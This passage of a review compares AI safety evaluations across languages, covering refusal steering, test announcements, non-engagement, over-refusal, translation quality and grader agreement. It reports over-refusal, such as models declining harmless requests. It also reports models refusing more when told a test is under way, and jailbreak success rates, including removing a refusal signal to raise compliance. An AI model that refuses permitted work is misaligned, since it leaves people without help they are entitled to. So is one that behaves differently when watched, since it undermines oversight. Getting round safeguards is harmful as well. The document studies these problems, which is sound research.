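Wang's team tested whether the signal produces refusal when researchers add it, while Oppong's team measured how much of the signal appears on its own. Both results can be true, because adding the signal can cause refusal in every language even if the signal barely appears on its own in some of them.

The effect also varies by language. Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language among Wang's 14, showed the smallest effect. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

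| Language | No change | English signal removed | English signal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

The English signal still controls refusal in all three languages. Adding it cut compliance by more than half in Bashkir and Tajik, although many requests still succeeded. But removing the signal calculated from Bashkir prompts raised compliance in English only from 4.9% to 5.9%.

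Ivanova also found that the result depends on which layer is measured. At layer 30, where the English signal came from, the Bashkir signal was unrelated to the English one. The Bashkir signal matched it best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at one fixed layer, such as layer 16 in the African study, can therefore miss a signal present at other layers. Ivanova tested only one model, so other models may not show the same shift.

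Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, provide the clearest link between the two findings. They calculated a signal from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still tended to score higher on this signal than harmless ones, even where the models rarely refused. But they scored lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages, so many of them fell short of the level at which models normally refuse.

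Aziz and colleagues then adjusted a small classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and used it to decide whether each prompt was harmful. They added the signal when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | High-resource languages | Swahili, before | Swahili, after | Amharic, before | Amharic, after |
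|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 86.2 | 96.7 | 72.7 | 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 4.4 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 38.6 | 53.7 | 9.8 | 32.3 |

Qwen refused slightly more than Llama in the high-resource languages but 15.7 points less in Swahili. After the intervention, Qwen again refused slightly more in Swahili, and the two were level in Amharic. This is rare, though not strong, evidence that acting on a proposed cause can undo a reversal, because Qwen's leads are only 2 to 3 points and the Swahili one could be chance.

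The requests that still succeeded did so for different reasons in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these requests harmless, so the team had not added the extra signal to them. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them harmful, and they succeeded even though the team had added the signal. A better classifier would therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's.

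The studies' results still conflict for some languages. Half of the values in the African study are negative, meaning that harmful prompts scored below harmless ones on the English signal. These include Amharic in Llama and Swahili in Qwen, where Aziz and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams used different prompts and layers, and Aziz's signal came from ten languages instead of English alone. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and taking both measurements on the same prompts and layers would help identify which.

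Two further studies from August 2026 support the idea that models can detect harm without refusing. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. Midway through the network, the model represents harm in nearly the same way in English and Indian languages. Strengthening or weakening that representation changes whether the model refuses, but a separate, later process produces the refusal. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) used English activations to restore refusals in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Igala on four models, though the method failed where the initial refusal rate was very low or very high.

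Together, these interventions show that strengthening the signal can cause a model to refuse in a low-resource language, but they do not explain why the signal is weaker in some models than in others.

### Telling models that they are taking a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may refuse more often than it would with ordinary users. If it recognizes tests better in one language than in another, its safety ranking could change between the two. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) examined part of this explanation in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They gave four open models 199 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Each request followed one of five introductions, from a plain greeting to a statement that the conversation was a scored safety test.

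Announcing the test raised refusals in every model and every language, by an average of 10.6 points in English and 14.4 points in the Indian languages. The effect did not come only from the idea of being watched. A note about a safety team reviewing the conversation raised refusals by 4.6 points more than a note about logging it to improve the product. The percentages of harmful requests refused in English and Kannada were:

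| Model | English, no announcement | English, test announced | Kannada, no announcement | Kannada, test announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 91.5 | 63.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 84.4 | 65.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 | 87.9 | 93.0 | 98.0 |

Without the announcement, Gemma refused less in English than in any other language, as Grok and a Llama model had in other tests. Gemma ranked last in English but first in Kannada. Qwen3 led Gemma by 9 points in English and trailed it by 29 in Kannada. Some of Gemma's caution was indiscriminate, since it refused 14.5% of harmless requests in Kannada and only 1.0% in English.

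Switching from English to Kannada shifted the gap between Gemma and Qwen3 by 38 points without the announcement and by about 13 points with it. Part of this reduction is unavoidable, because refusal rates near 100% leave little room for models to differ. But Gemma still led by 9 points in Kannada when both models received the announcement. If the announcement was equally clear to both models in both languages, unequal recognition of tests seems unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

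Garg and colleagues found that telling models about a test changes their behavior, by different amounts in different models and languages. They did not measure whether the models notice a test when no one tells them about it. It therefore remains a hypothesis that models recognize tests more readily in some languages and change rank because of it.

### Uneven safety training

Uneven safety training could explain several of these differences, but outside researchers have difficulty studying it because developers rarely publish their training data. Consistent with this explanation, average refusal of harmful requests in the 23-language study by Aziz and colleagues fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Oppong and colleagues say that developers of models as small as the ones in their study do not specifically train them for safety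 in African languages.

Languages with little safety data usually have little ordinary text as well, so a drop in refusal in these languages could come from poor safety training or from a poor grasp of the language. Comparing models does not show which is the cause. From high-resource to low-resource languages, refusal fell by 24 points in Gemma, 51 in Llama and 57 in Qwen. Gemma may have had better multilingual safety training, or it may handle the low-resource languages better in general.

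Models built for the same country also respond differently to a change of language. In the direct-request test by Lee and colleagues, HyperCLOVA X complied 15.0 points less often in Korean than in English and Kanana 2 7.1 points less often, while K-EXAONE and Solar Open showed almost no difference. Training a model for Korean users evidently does not determine how much safer it will be in Korean than in English.

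Several teams have developed ways to narrow the safety gap between languages with additional training. If the added training works, it shows that training can strengthen refusals, but not that a lack of training caused the original weakness. A more direct test would give identical copies of one model the same amount of safety training, each in a different mix of languages. If the copies' safety ranking then differed between English and Swahili, the mix of training languages would be the cause, because nothing else would differ between the copies.

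## Whether a low attack success rate reflects safety or failure to understand

A model that can't follow a Swahili prompt gives no harmful help, so it can have a low attack success rate without being safe. In 2023, GPT-4 often failed this way in Hmong and Guarani. If some models still do so more often than others, a ranking by attack success rate will put weak models above safer ones.

### Four outcomes behind one rate

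A harmful prompt in Swahili can have four outcomes. The model may give a harmful answer, or it may understand the request and refuse. It may fail to engage with the request, for example by naming the language or producing garbled text. Or it may refuse only because the prompt is in Swahili. The attack success rate counts only the first outcome, so it doesn't distinguish between the other three.

The invented counts below are for 100 harmful prompts in Swahili.

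| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal with understanding | 80 | 20 |
| Non-engagement | 7 | 45 |
| Refusal of anything in Swahili | 3 | 25 |

Both models have an attack success rate of 10%. If the last two outcomes are as common with harmless requests as with harmful ones, model A will answer 90 out of 100 harmless Swahili requests and model B only 30.

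B's low rate also depends on its weak Swahili and blanket refusals. B responded to the content of only 30 harmful prompts, and it gave harmful answers to 10 of those. If its developer fixed both problems but changed nothing else, B's attack success rate would rise to about 33%. The same changes would raise A's rate only to 11%.

Graders can usually tell from an answer when a model has not engaged with the prompt. It is harder to detect a model that refuses every prompt in a language, because its refusal of a harmful prompt looks like any other refusal. Testers need to include harmless prompts in the same language to see whether the model refuses those too.

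### Irrelevant answers from local models

XL-SafetyBench (Choi and colleagues), a test of jailbreaks written for ten countries, measures non-engagement separately as the "neutral-safe rate", the share of answers that are irrelevant or incoherent but harmless. Besides the ten leading models, the team tested 27 local ones, three for each country except the United States. Each local model was built for its country's language and received that country's 450 prompts.

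On average, about 62% of the local models' answers were harmful, 19% were irrelevant or incoherent, and 18% were proper refusals. Most local models therefore understood enough to be unsafe. But seven local models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of these failed to engage more often than they refused.

The table compares local models given the same prompts in the same language. The last column shows the harmful share of the answers that engaged with the prompt (the attack success rate divided by the share of answers that engaged). All figures are percentages.

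| Language | Model | Harmful | Non-engagement | Refusal | Harmful share when engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Param2-17B | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 | 88.6 |
| Hindi | Sarvam-105B | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 | 35.3 |
| Japanese | LLM-JP-4-32B | 59.3 | 39.6 | 1.1 | 98.2 |
| Japanese | Stockmark-2-100B | 81.1 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 89.9 |
| Japanese | Rakuten-AI-3.0 | 84.9 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 89.1 |
| Korean | SOLAR-100B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 47.8 |
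| Korean | EXAONE-236B | 45.6 | 3.6 | 50.8 | 47.3 |
| Korean | A.X-K1 | 90.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 92.5 |

Param2 has a lower attack success rate than Sarvam-105B, the other Hindi model, but it properly refused only 3.1% of the jailbreaks, while Sarvam-105B refused almost two thirds of them. When Param2 did engage with a prompt, nearly all its answers were harmful.

Ranking the three Japanese models by refusals instead of attack success rate reverses their order, although Stockmark and Rakuten are too close to separate. LLM-JP had the lowest attack success rate of the three but almost never refused. In Korean, EXAONE refused more often than SOLAR, but the two are level when only engaged answers are counted.

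Some models with low attack success rates still rank as safer after accounting for failures to understand. CroissantLLM ranks as safer than Lucie-7B, another French model, and the Turkish model Kumru-2B ranks as safer than Trendyol-8B, also Turkish. Both results hold whether the models are ranked by refusals or by the share of engaged answers that are harmful.

### What the correlation of −0.81 shows

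Across the 27 local models, the correlation between attack success rate and non-engagement is −0.81. Models that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones.

Part of this correlation is automatic, as Choi and colleagues point out, because an answer can't be both harmful and irrelevant. The three shares (harmful answers, non-engagement and refusals) always add up to 100%. If all three vary equally between models, with variance V, and every pair has the same covariance C, then 3V + 6C = 0 because the total never varies, and the correlation C/V is −0.5. So −0.81 should be compared with a value closer to −0.5 than to zero. The correlation still suggests that non-engagement accounts for more of the difference between local models than refusal does.

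The correlation can't explain why a particular model has a low attack success rate. Sarvam-105B, for example, was among the seven models with the lowest rates, yet it almost always engaged. The correlation also compares models that received different prompts in different languages, so it doesn't show that any one model becomes less harmful as its understanding gets worse.

A model can know the language and still not engage. Two other results from the same study help separate the possible causes. One is the model's score on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. The other is how many of 100 harmless everyday scenarios, written in the local language, the model engaged with.

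CroissantLLM and Kumru seem not to have understood the prompts. CroissantLLM scored 21.6% on the knowledge test and engaged with only 25% of the harmless scenarios, while Kumru scored 23.1% and engaged with 57%. SOLAR scored 82.0% in Korean and LLM-JP scored 77.6% in Japanese, and both engaged with 99% of the scenarios. Param2 engaged with 92%. These three models could follow ordinary requests in their languages, so something about the jailbreaks must have disrupted their responses.

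All three models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the team removed that reasoning before grading, so an answer that stopped partway through its reasoning could have looked irrelevant. But the team treated EXAONE and A.X-K1 the same way, and those two rarely failed to engage. The long, convoluted jailbreaks may also have confused some models more than others.

### Grok's lower rates outside English

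Failure to understand could also explain why Grok gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested this by having GPT-4.1-mini read Grok's answers in four languages and mark those that showed it had not understood the prompt's language, such as requests for a translation or replies in an unrelated language. The study then removed these answers and recalculated the attack success rates. The figures below are percentages for all 16 Grok configurations combined.

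| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 4.0 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 0.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

Across the three low-resource languages, 2.2% of the answers showed incomprehension. Removing them raised each attack success rate by less than 1 point, and the English rate stayed 6 to 10 points above the others. Incomprehension could explain the whole gap only if it accounted for about 45% of Grok's Bengali answers and 31% of its Javanese ones, which would mean the grader had missed a great many cases.

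The check leaves the fourth outcome open, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to count every refusal of a harmful request as genuine. If Grok refused some prompts merely because they were in Bengali, GPT-4.1-mini would have counted those refusals as safe behavior. The researchers also read 300 answers from configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages, which fits either explanation.

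Some indirect evidence against blanket refusal comes from Grok-4.20, a different version, which engaged with 99.9% of Choi and colleagues' harmless scenarios across ten languages. But the ten did not include Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. A direct test would be to give Grok harmless requests in these three languages and in English, and compare refusal rates.

### Harmless requests in Korean

ROK-FORTRESS, the English–Korean test by Lee and colleagues, pairs each of its 1,235 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar subject. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the five closed and five open models refused when only the language changed.

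| Prompts | Closed, English | Closed, Korean | Open, English | Open, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 61.2 | 65.9 | 23.2 | 26.5 |
| Harmless | 7.0 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 5.9 |

In the closed models, switching to Korean raised the refusal rate by 4.7 points for harmful prompts and 4.3 points for harmless ones, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed (54.2 points in English and 54.6 in Korean). These models refused more in Korean without becoming better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the open models, refusals rose more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

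The closed models refused 14.7% of the harmless prompts that were in Korean and about Korea, about double the English figure of 7.0%. This difference is only partly an effect of language, because the English figure also includes prompts without a national setting. The closed models refused 10.9% of the English versions of the prompts about Korea.

Extra refusals don't account for the whole drop in harm scores in Korean. When Lee and colleagues compared only the answers in which a model had not refused, 12 of the 14 models still had significantly lower harm scores in Korean. Claude Opus 4.5's score was 8.3 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 10.7 points lower. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3, which had also shown no significant drop when refusals were included.

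The remaining drop could have several causes. A model may deliberately hold back dangerous details in Korean, or it may be less able to supply them. The harm score depends on specific details, so a vague answer scores lower whatever the reason. Selection could also contribute. If a model refuses the most dangerous prompts more often in Korean, the prompts left in the comparison will be milder.

The grader was instructed to count an answer on an entirely different topic as a refusal, so some of the recorded refusals may be cases of the model not engaging with the request.

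### Prompts that test ability

On some prompts, a model looks safer in one language only because it can't do the task in that language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, from September 2026, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 HarmBench prompts in English and five other languages. Twenty-five of the prompts tested whether the model would reproduce copyrighted text. Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The paper left the copyright prompts out of its results on the grounds that they measured capability instead of safety.

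These prompts could have a large effect on a score. If a model reproduced all 25 texts in English and none in Yoruba, its attack success rate on the full set would fall by 25 points with no change in its safety. A model that was better at Yoruba would have a smaller drop and could rank as less safe. The paper tested only one model, so it identifies a flawed type of prompt but doesn't show that a ranking changed.

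Neuwinger and colleagues also excluded the copyright prompts from their HarmBench comparison, so this problem does not affect their ranking of eight open models. Other tasks that require fluent or expert writing, such as composing a persuasive fake news article, could have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Rankings that count both kinds of error

Counting over-refusal changes the order of those eight models considerably. Neuwinger and colleagues also filled the templates of their harmful prompts with harmless terms, so the two versions have similar wording. A simple way to combine the results is to add the attack success rate on translated harmful prompts to the refusal rate on harmless ones. The table gives the refusal rates in percent and the models' ranks before and after this addition.

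| Model | Over-refusal, HarmBench | Rank by ASR | Rank by both | Over-refusal, WildGuardMix | Rank by ASR | Rank by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5 | 1= | 1 | 17.0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.8 | 1= | 8 | 45.1 | 2 | 8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 25.1 | 3 | 7 | 29.6 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.2 | 4 | 2 | 7.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.7 | 5 | 3 | 12.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 6 | 6 | 12.2 | 6 | 6 |
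| Apertus-70B | 5.3 | 7 | 4= | 7.5 | 8 | 5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.6 | 8 | 4= | 6.1 | 7 | 2 |

GPT-OSS-20B drops from joint first place to last on HarmBench and from second place to last on WildGuardMix because it refused many harmless requests. Olmo rises on both sets because it refused few of them.

Adding the two rates treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which few people would accept for requests about weapons. GPT-OSS ranks ahead of Gemma on HarmBench if a harmful answer counts as more than about 7.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, and on WildGuardMix if it counts as more than about 14 times as bad. But GPT-OSS does not rank ahead of Qwen under any weighting, because Qwen had an equal or lower attack success rate on both sets and far fewer needless refusals.

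The harmless labels are a more serious problem because human raters agreed with only 65% of them. If that figure applies to both sets and GPT-OSS refused every prompt whose label the raters rejected, those prompts could account for all its refusals on HarmBench. On WildGuardMix, it would still have refused at least 15% of the harmless prompts. Under the same assumptions, Gemma and Qwen would look less safe, because they answered many prompts that the raters did not consider harmless.

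Safety training can lower a model's attack success rate with or without making it refuse more harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models on their data. After the first stage, Olmo-3-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. After two stages, Apertus-8B's attack success rate fell from 10.3% to 1.4%, and its refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 10.3% to 6.3%. A ranking by attack success rate would count both changes as improvements and would not show this difference in refusals. Apertus-8B did get worse at school mathematics, with its score on the GSM8K test falling from 63.3% to 51.4%.

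The order of the ten leading models in XL-SafetyBench would change much less, because their non-engagement rates on the jailbreaks were close to zero and they engaged with 97% to 100% of the harmless scenarios. Their command of a language doesn't explain their scores either. After Choi and colleagues removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation between knowledge-test scores and attack success rates was −0.03.

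The two Claude models engaged with almost every harmless scenario, so they did not take the top places by refusing every prompt in some languages. But those scenarios were everyday tasks such as planning an event, so they don't measure how often Claude refuses harmless questions about drugs, weapons or fraud, where over-refusal is most likely.

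## Whether translated prompts and automatic graders work equally well in every language

Every score in a cross-language comparison depends on the translated prompts and the grader that labels the answers. Both may work worse in Swahili than in English, but they can reverse the ranking of two models only if their errors favor one model over the other.

The earlier formula for the measured attack success rate makes this precise for graders. It can be rearranged as:

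measured ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A true gap of 10 points between two models then appears as 8.5 points. If the grader catches only 70% in Swahili and wrongly flags 20%, the same gap appears as 5 points. The safer model still scores better, but chance can more easily reverse the ranking.

The order of the models can change when the grader's accuracy differs between them. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of Swahili prompts and model B to 15%. If the grader catches 90% of A's harmful answers but only half of B's, and never flags a safe answer, the measured rates are 9% for A and 7.5% for B, so B looks safer even though it gives more harmful answers.

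### Translation errors in MultiJail

Some of the MultiJail prompts are badly translated, even though native speakers translated them. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali compared all 315 translations in their language with the English originals. Of the 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, or 11% in total.

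Of the 50 prompts with the most extreme language-specific gaps (τ in the IRT model), six were severely mistranslated, compared with about two expected by chance. In one Bengali prompt, slang for starting a car without its key became a phrase about heating the car. In another, "drugs" became "medicine". Models gave more unsafe answers to all six than the language's general difficulty would predict. But mistranslation can't be the whole explanation, because the Thai version of the car prompt, which is not among the six, had almost as large a gap as the Bengali one (7.9 against 8.2).

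Translation quality made little difference overall. Automatic measures of quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ, as noted earlier, and native speakers' ratings explained even less. The average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones, but only 40 of the 945 translations were poor. Bringing those 40 up to the level of the good ones would lower the average difficulty by about 0.02, far less than 0.38, the standard deviation of δ, the term for how a language affects a particular model.

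The 1% figure is less certain for the languages where translation errors are most likely. No native speaker rated the Swahili or Javanese prompts, so the estimate for those languages depends on automatic measures of translation quality. In languages that had both, the automatic measures correlated only weakly with native speakers' ratings, from 0.09 in Chinese to 0.29 in Bengali. Measures this noisy will hide part of any real effect of translation quality.

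Even an accurate translation can change how a prompt comes across. The native speakers rechecked 30 prompts that had a perfect translation score and an extreme τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or a US Social Security number. In five of the 12, they also thought the request read differently in their culture, for example as less threatening or less specific.

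### Translation quality in four African languages

A second study found a much stronger link between translation and attack success. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) used multi-turn jailbreaks, which lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages. They translated these conversations into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa with Google Translate. To measure translation quality, they translated each prompt back into English and calculated its BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 1 based on how many words and phrases match the original.

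The researchers kept the 55 conversations with the best translations, sent them to seven models and labelled the answers by hand. For three of the models, native speakers then corrected the first message of each conversation and wrote the later ones themselves, adapting to the model's answers. The success rates are averages over models.

| Language | BLEU score | Success rate, machine translation (%) | Success rate, human testers (%) |
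|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 0.67 | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Swahili | 0.52 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| isiZulu | 0.50 | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| isiXhosa | 0.48 | 45.7 | 58.0 |

The correlation between BLEU score and attack success was 0.92. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation, rather than stronger safeguards, explains the low attack success rates in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Irrelevant and garbled answers were also more common in those languages.

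Four languages are too few to establish this. With four data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.92 runs from about −0.36 to almost 1. Google Translate and the models also both tend to do better in languages with more text, so the models' own command of each language could produce the same pattern.

The results from human testers are also inconclusive. Success rose by 12 to 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu, and by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct. Marx and Dunaiski take the isiXhosa and isiZulu gains as confirmation that translation had been the problem, but much of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies. The testers' skill also varied widely, with individual success rates in isiZulu from 29% to 79%.

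The safest model was mostly the same across languages, whatever caused the lower rates. Under machine translation, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest rate in English (52.7%), Afrikaans (60.0%), Swahili (41.8%) and isiXhosa (21.8%). The least safe model changed from GPT-4o-mini in English (83.6%) to Grok-3-mini in isiXhosa (58.2%), so GPT-4o-mini's rate must have fallen by at least 25 points between the two languages.

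### Why the two studies can both be right

The IRT model removes each language's average difficulty before it estimates τ. If nearly every isiXhosa translation were slightly wrong, the errors would raise or lower that average but hardly change τ, so the 1% figure would not reflect them. The correlation of 0.92 would, because it compares whole languages.

Averaging also strengthens correlations. Within one language, what a prompt asks for affects the result much more than whether its translation is good or merely adequate, so translation quality predicts little for any single prompt. Averaging over many prompts cancels most of the differences in content and leaves whatever the translations have in common.

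Better translations were associated with slightly safer answers in MultiJail but with more harmful ones in the African languages. The type of prompt may explain the difference. A clumsy translation can disguise a short, direct request while leaving it clear enough to answer. A multi-turn jailbreak depends on a sequence of messages, and a bad translation of one can make the rest ineffective.

Marx and Dunaiski also tested direct requests by translating 47 MultiJail prompts into the same four languages. Every model had its lowest attack success rate in English, which fits this explanation, although only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language. Poor translation may therefore make models look less safe on one kind of test and safer on another.

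### Two wordings in the same language

A prompt's difficulty cancels out of the IRT comparison between two models only if rewording it affects both models in the same way. Neuwinger and colleagues have data that test this, because they made a main template and two paraphrases in every language for each WildGuardMix prompt. Averaged over languages, the paraphrases succeeded more often than the main template against all seven models compared, by up to 3.7 points.

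The effect varied much more between models in Chinese. Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B and raised it by 4.3 points for Apertus-8B. Across original and paraphrased prompts combined, their rates were 12.2% and 15.0%. If paraphrases make up two thirds of the prompts, the separate rates are as follows.

| Chinese prompts | Llama-3.3-70B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
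| Main templates | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Paraphrases | 10.5% | 16.4% |

Apertus is safer than Llama on the main templates but less safe on the paraphrases, even though the language is the same. Apertus's lead on the main templates could partly be chance, because the prompts come from only 500 originals. But the gap between the two models shifts by more than 9 points, which is large enough to account for some of the smaller reversals between languages.

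The paraphrases had no such general effect on HarmBench. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that rewording a jailbreak changes the framing that makes it work, while a reworded direct request is mostly the same request. Reversals on direct requests are therefore less likely to be caused by chance differences in wording.

### Translated and localized prompts

Localization changes a prompt more than rewording does. Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B write a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organizations, events and institutions. Gemma then inserted these into the translated templates where they fit, and could rephrase the surrounding text. In a small human study covering 11 languages, raters scored the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels.

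The table compares attack success rates, in percent, on the two types of prompt.

| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localized | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
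| Apertus-8B | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 13.0 | 6.0 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 |

On HarmBench, Apertus-8B was less safe with localized prompts than with translated ones, while most of the other models were safer. Its rate of unsafe responses rose in 39 of the 58 languages that had both types of prompt, while Apertus-70B's fell in 54. Apertus-8B was 2.9 points safer than Apertus-70B on translated prompts but 6.2 points less safe on localized ones. On WildGuardMix, Apertus-8B was safer than Apertus-70B on both types, but the gap shrank from 3.7 points on translated prompts to 0.6 on localized ones.

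Apertus-8B also dropped behind Olmo on HarmBench, though only by 0.3 points. No other pair changed places there, and tau-b between the translated and localized rankings is 0.84. On WildGuardMix, two pairs changed places, and tau-b is 0.86.

The models' ranking on the original English prompts agrees about as poorly with their ranking on localized prompts as with their ranking on translated ones. Between the English and localized rankings, tau-b is 0.31 on HarmBench and tau is 0.50 on WildGuardMix. Olmo ties for first in English on HarmBench but comes seventh on localized prompts, so its fall is not limited to prompts that carry American or generic references into other languages.

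The localized set has about 160 HarmBench prompts per language, compared with as many as 3,000 translated ones. A further check compared the two types on the same requests in twelve languages. It also included localized prompts in which Gemma could only insert the local name and make any grammatical changes the name required.

| Prompts | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic terms | 11.2% | 14.0% |
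| Local terms, rephrased | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Local terms, wording fixed | 13.1% | 13.3% |

Apertus-8B again lost most of its lead over Olmo but did not fall behind. The set of requests that succeeded changed more than the overall rates did. With the number of prompts matched, only 40% to 45% of the requests that worked with either generic or local terms worked with both. Two models could therefore have the same rate on translated and localized prompts while failing on quite different requests.

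### Grader agreement in English and Korean

Poor grading is harder to notice than a bad translation, because few teams check their graders in every language. Lee and colleagues did so in English and Korean. Two people labelled answers to 97 tasks in up to four versions each, deciding 1,489 yes-or-no questions about harmful details. The team then compared language models with these human labels, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

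kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87. The table gives the values for nine of the graders.

| Grader | Original English | Translated Korean | Localized Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
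| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Solar Open | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Kanana 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| K-EXAONE | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Most graders scored 0.05 to 0.15 lower in Korean, though a few, such as Kanana 2 on translated prompts, scored no lower. The Claude models were the best graders in English but had some of the largest drops. Local content explains part of the drop, since Opus also fell to 0.70 on English prompts about Korea. Each score is based on fewer than 100 tasks, so small differences between graders mean little.

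A team that checked its graders only in English could easily choose the wrong ones for other languages. Lee and colleagues tried every possible panel of three graders and scored each with F1, which is high only if the panel catches most harmful details and raises few false alarms. The panel that did best on the original English prompts (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and o4-mini) scored 0.882 on them but 0.754 on the localized Korean ones, where the best panel scored 0.855. Lee and colleagues instead used HyperCLOVA X, o4-mini and Kimi K2, which scored between 0.783 and 0.864 on all four versions of the prompts.

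Weaker grading in Korean did not change the study's conclusion that harm scores are lower in that language. Five alternative panels gave average harm scores between 34.8 and 37.1 out of 100, close to the 34.7 from the human labels. Harm scores from the human grading of five models were also lower in Korean, although only two of the differences were statistically significant.

These checks support the average effect of Korean more strongly than they support the rankings. The human-labelled answers came from five models, with only 18 to 22 tasks for each. A grader could be right on average but too lenient towards one model in Korean. All three graders on the chosen panel were among the 14 models tested, so each helped to grade its own answers.

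### Grader agreement in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* used MultiJail to compare graders in more languages. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all graded the same 9,450 answers. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several graders, was 0.78 in English, 0.80 in Korean, 0.72 in Swahili, 0.68 in Bengali and 0.66 in Javanese. English had no special advantage over other well-resourced languages, but the graders agreed less in Bengali and Javanese, two of the three low-resource languages.

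Agreement with people is harder to judge, because the two human evaluators labelled only 30 answers per language. GPT-5.2's labels matched both evaluators' perfectly in Swahili, but the evaluators read the Swahili answers in Google translation, so they would have missed any harmful detail that the translation lost.

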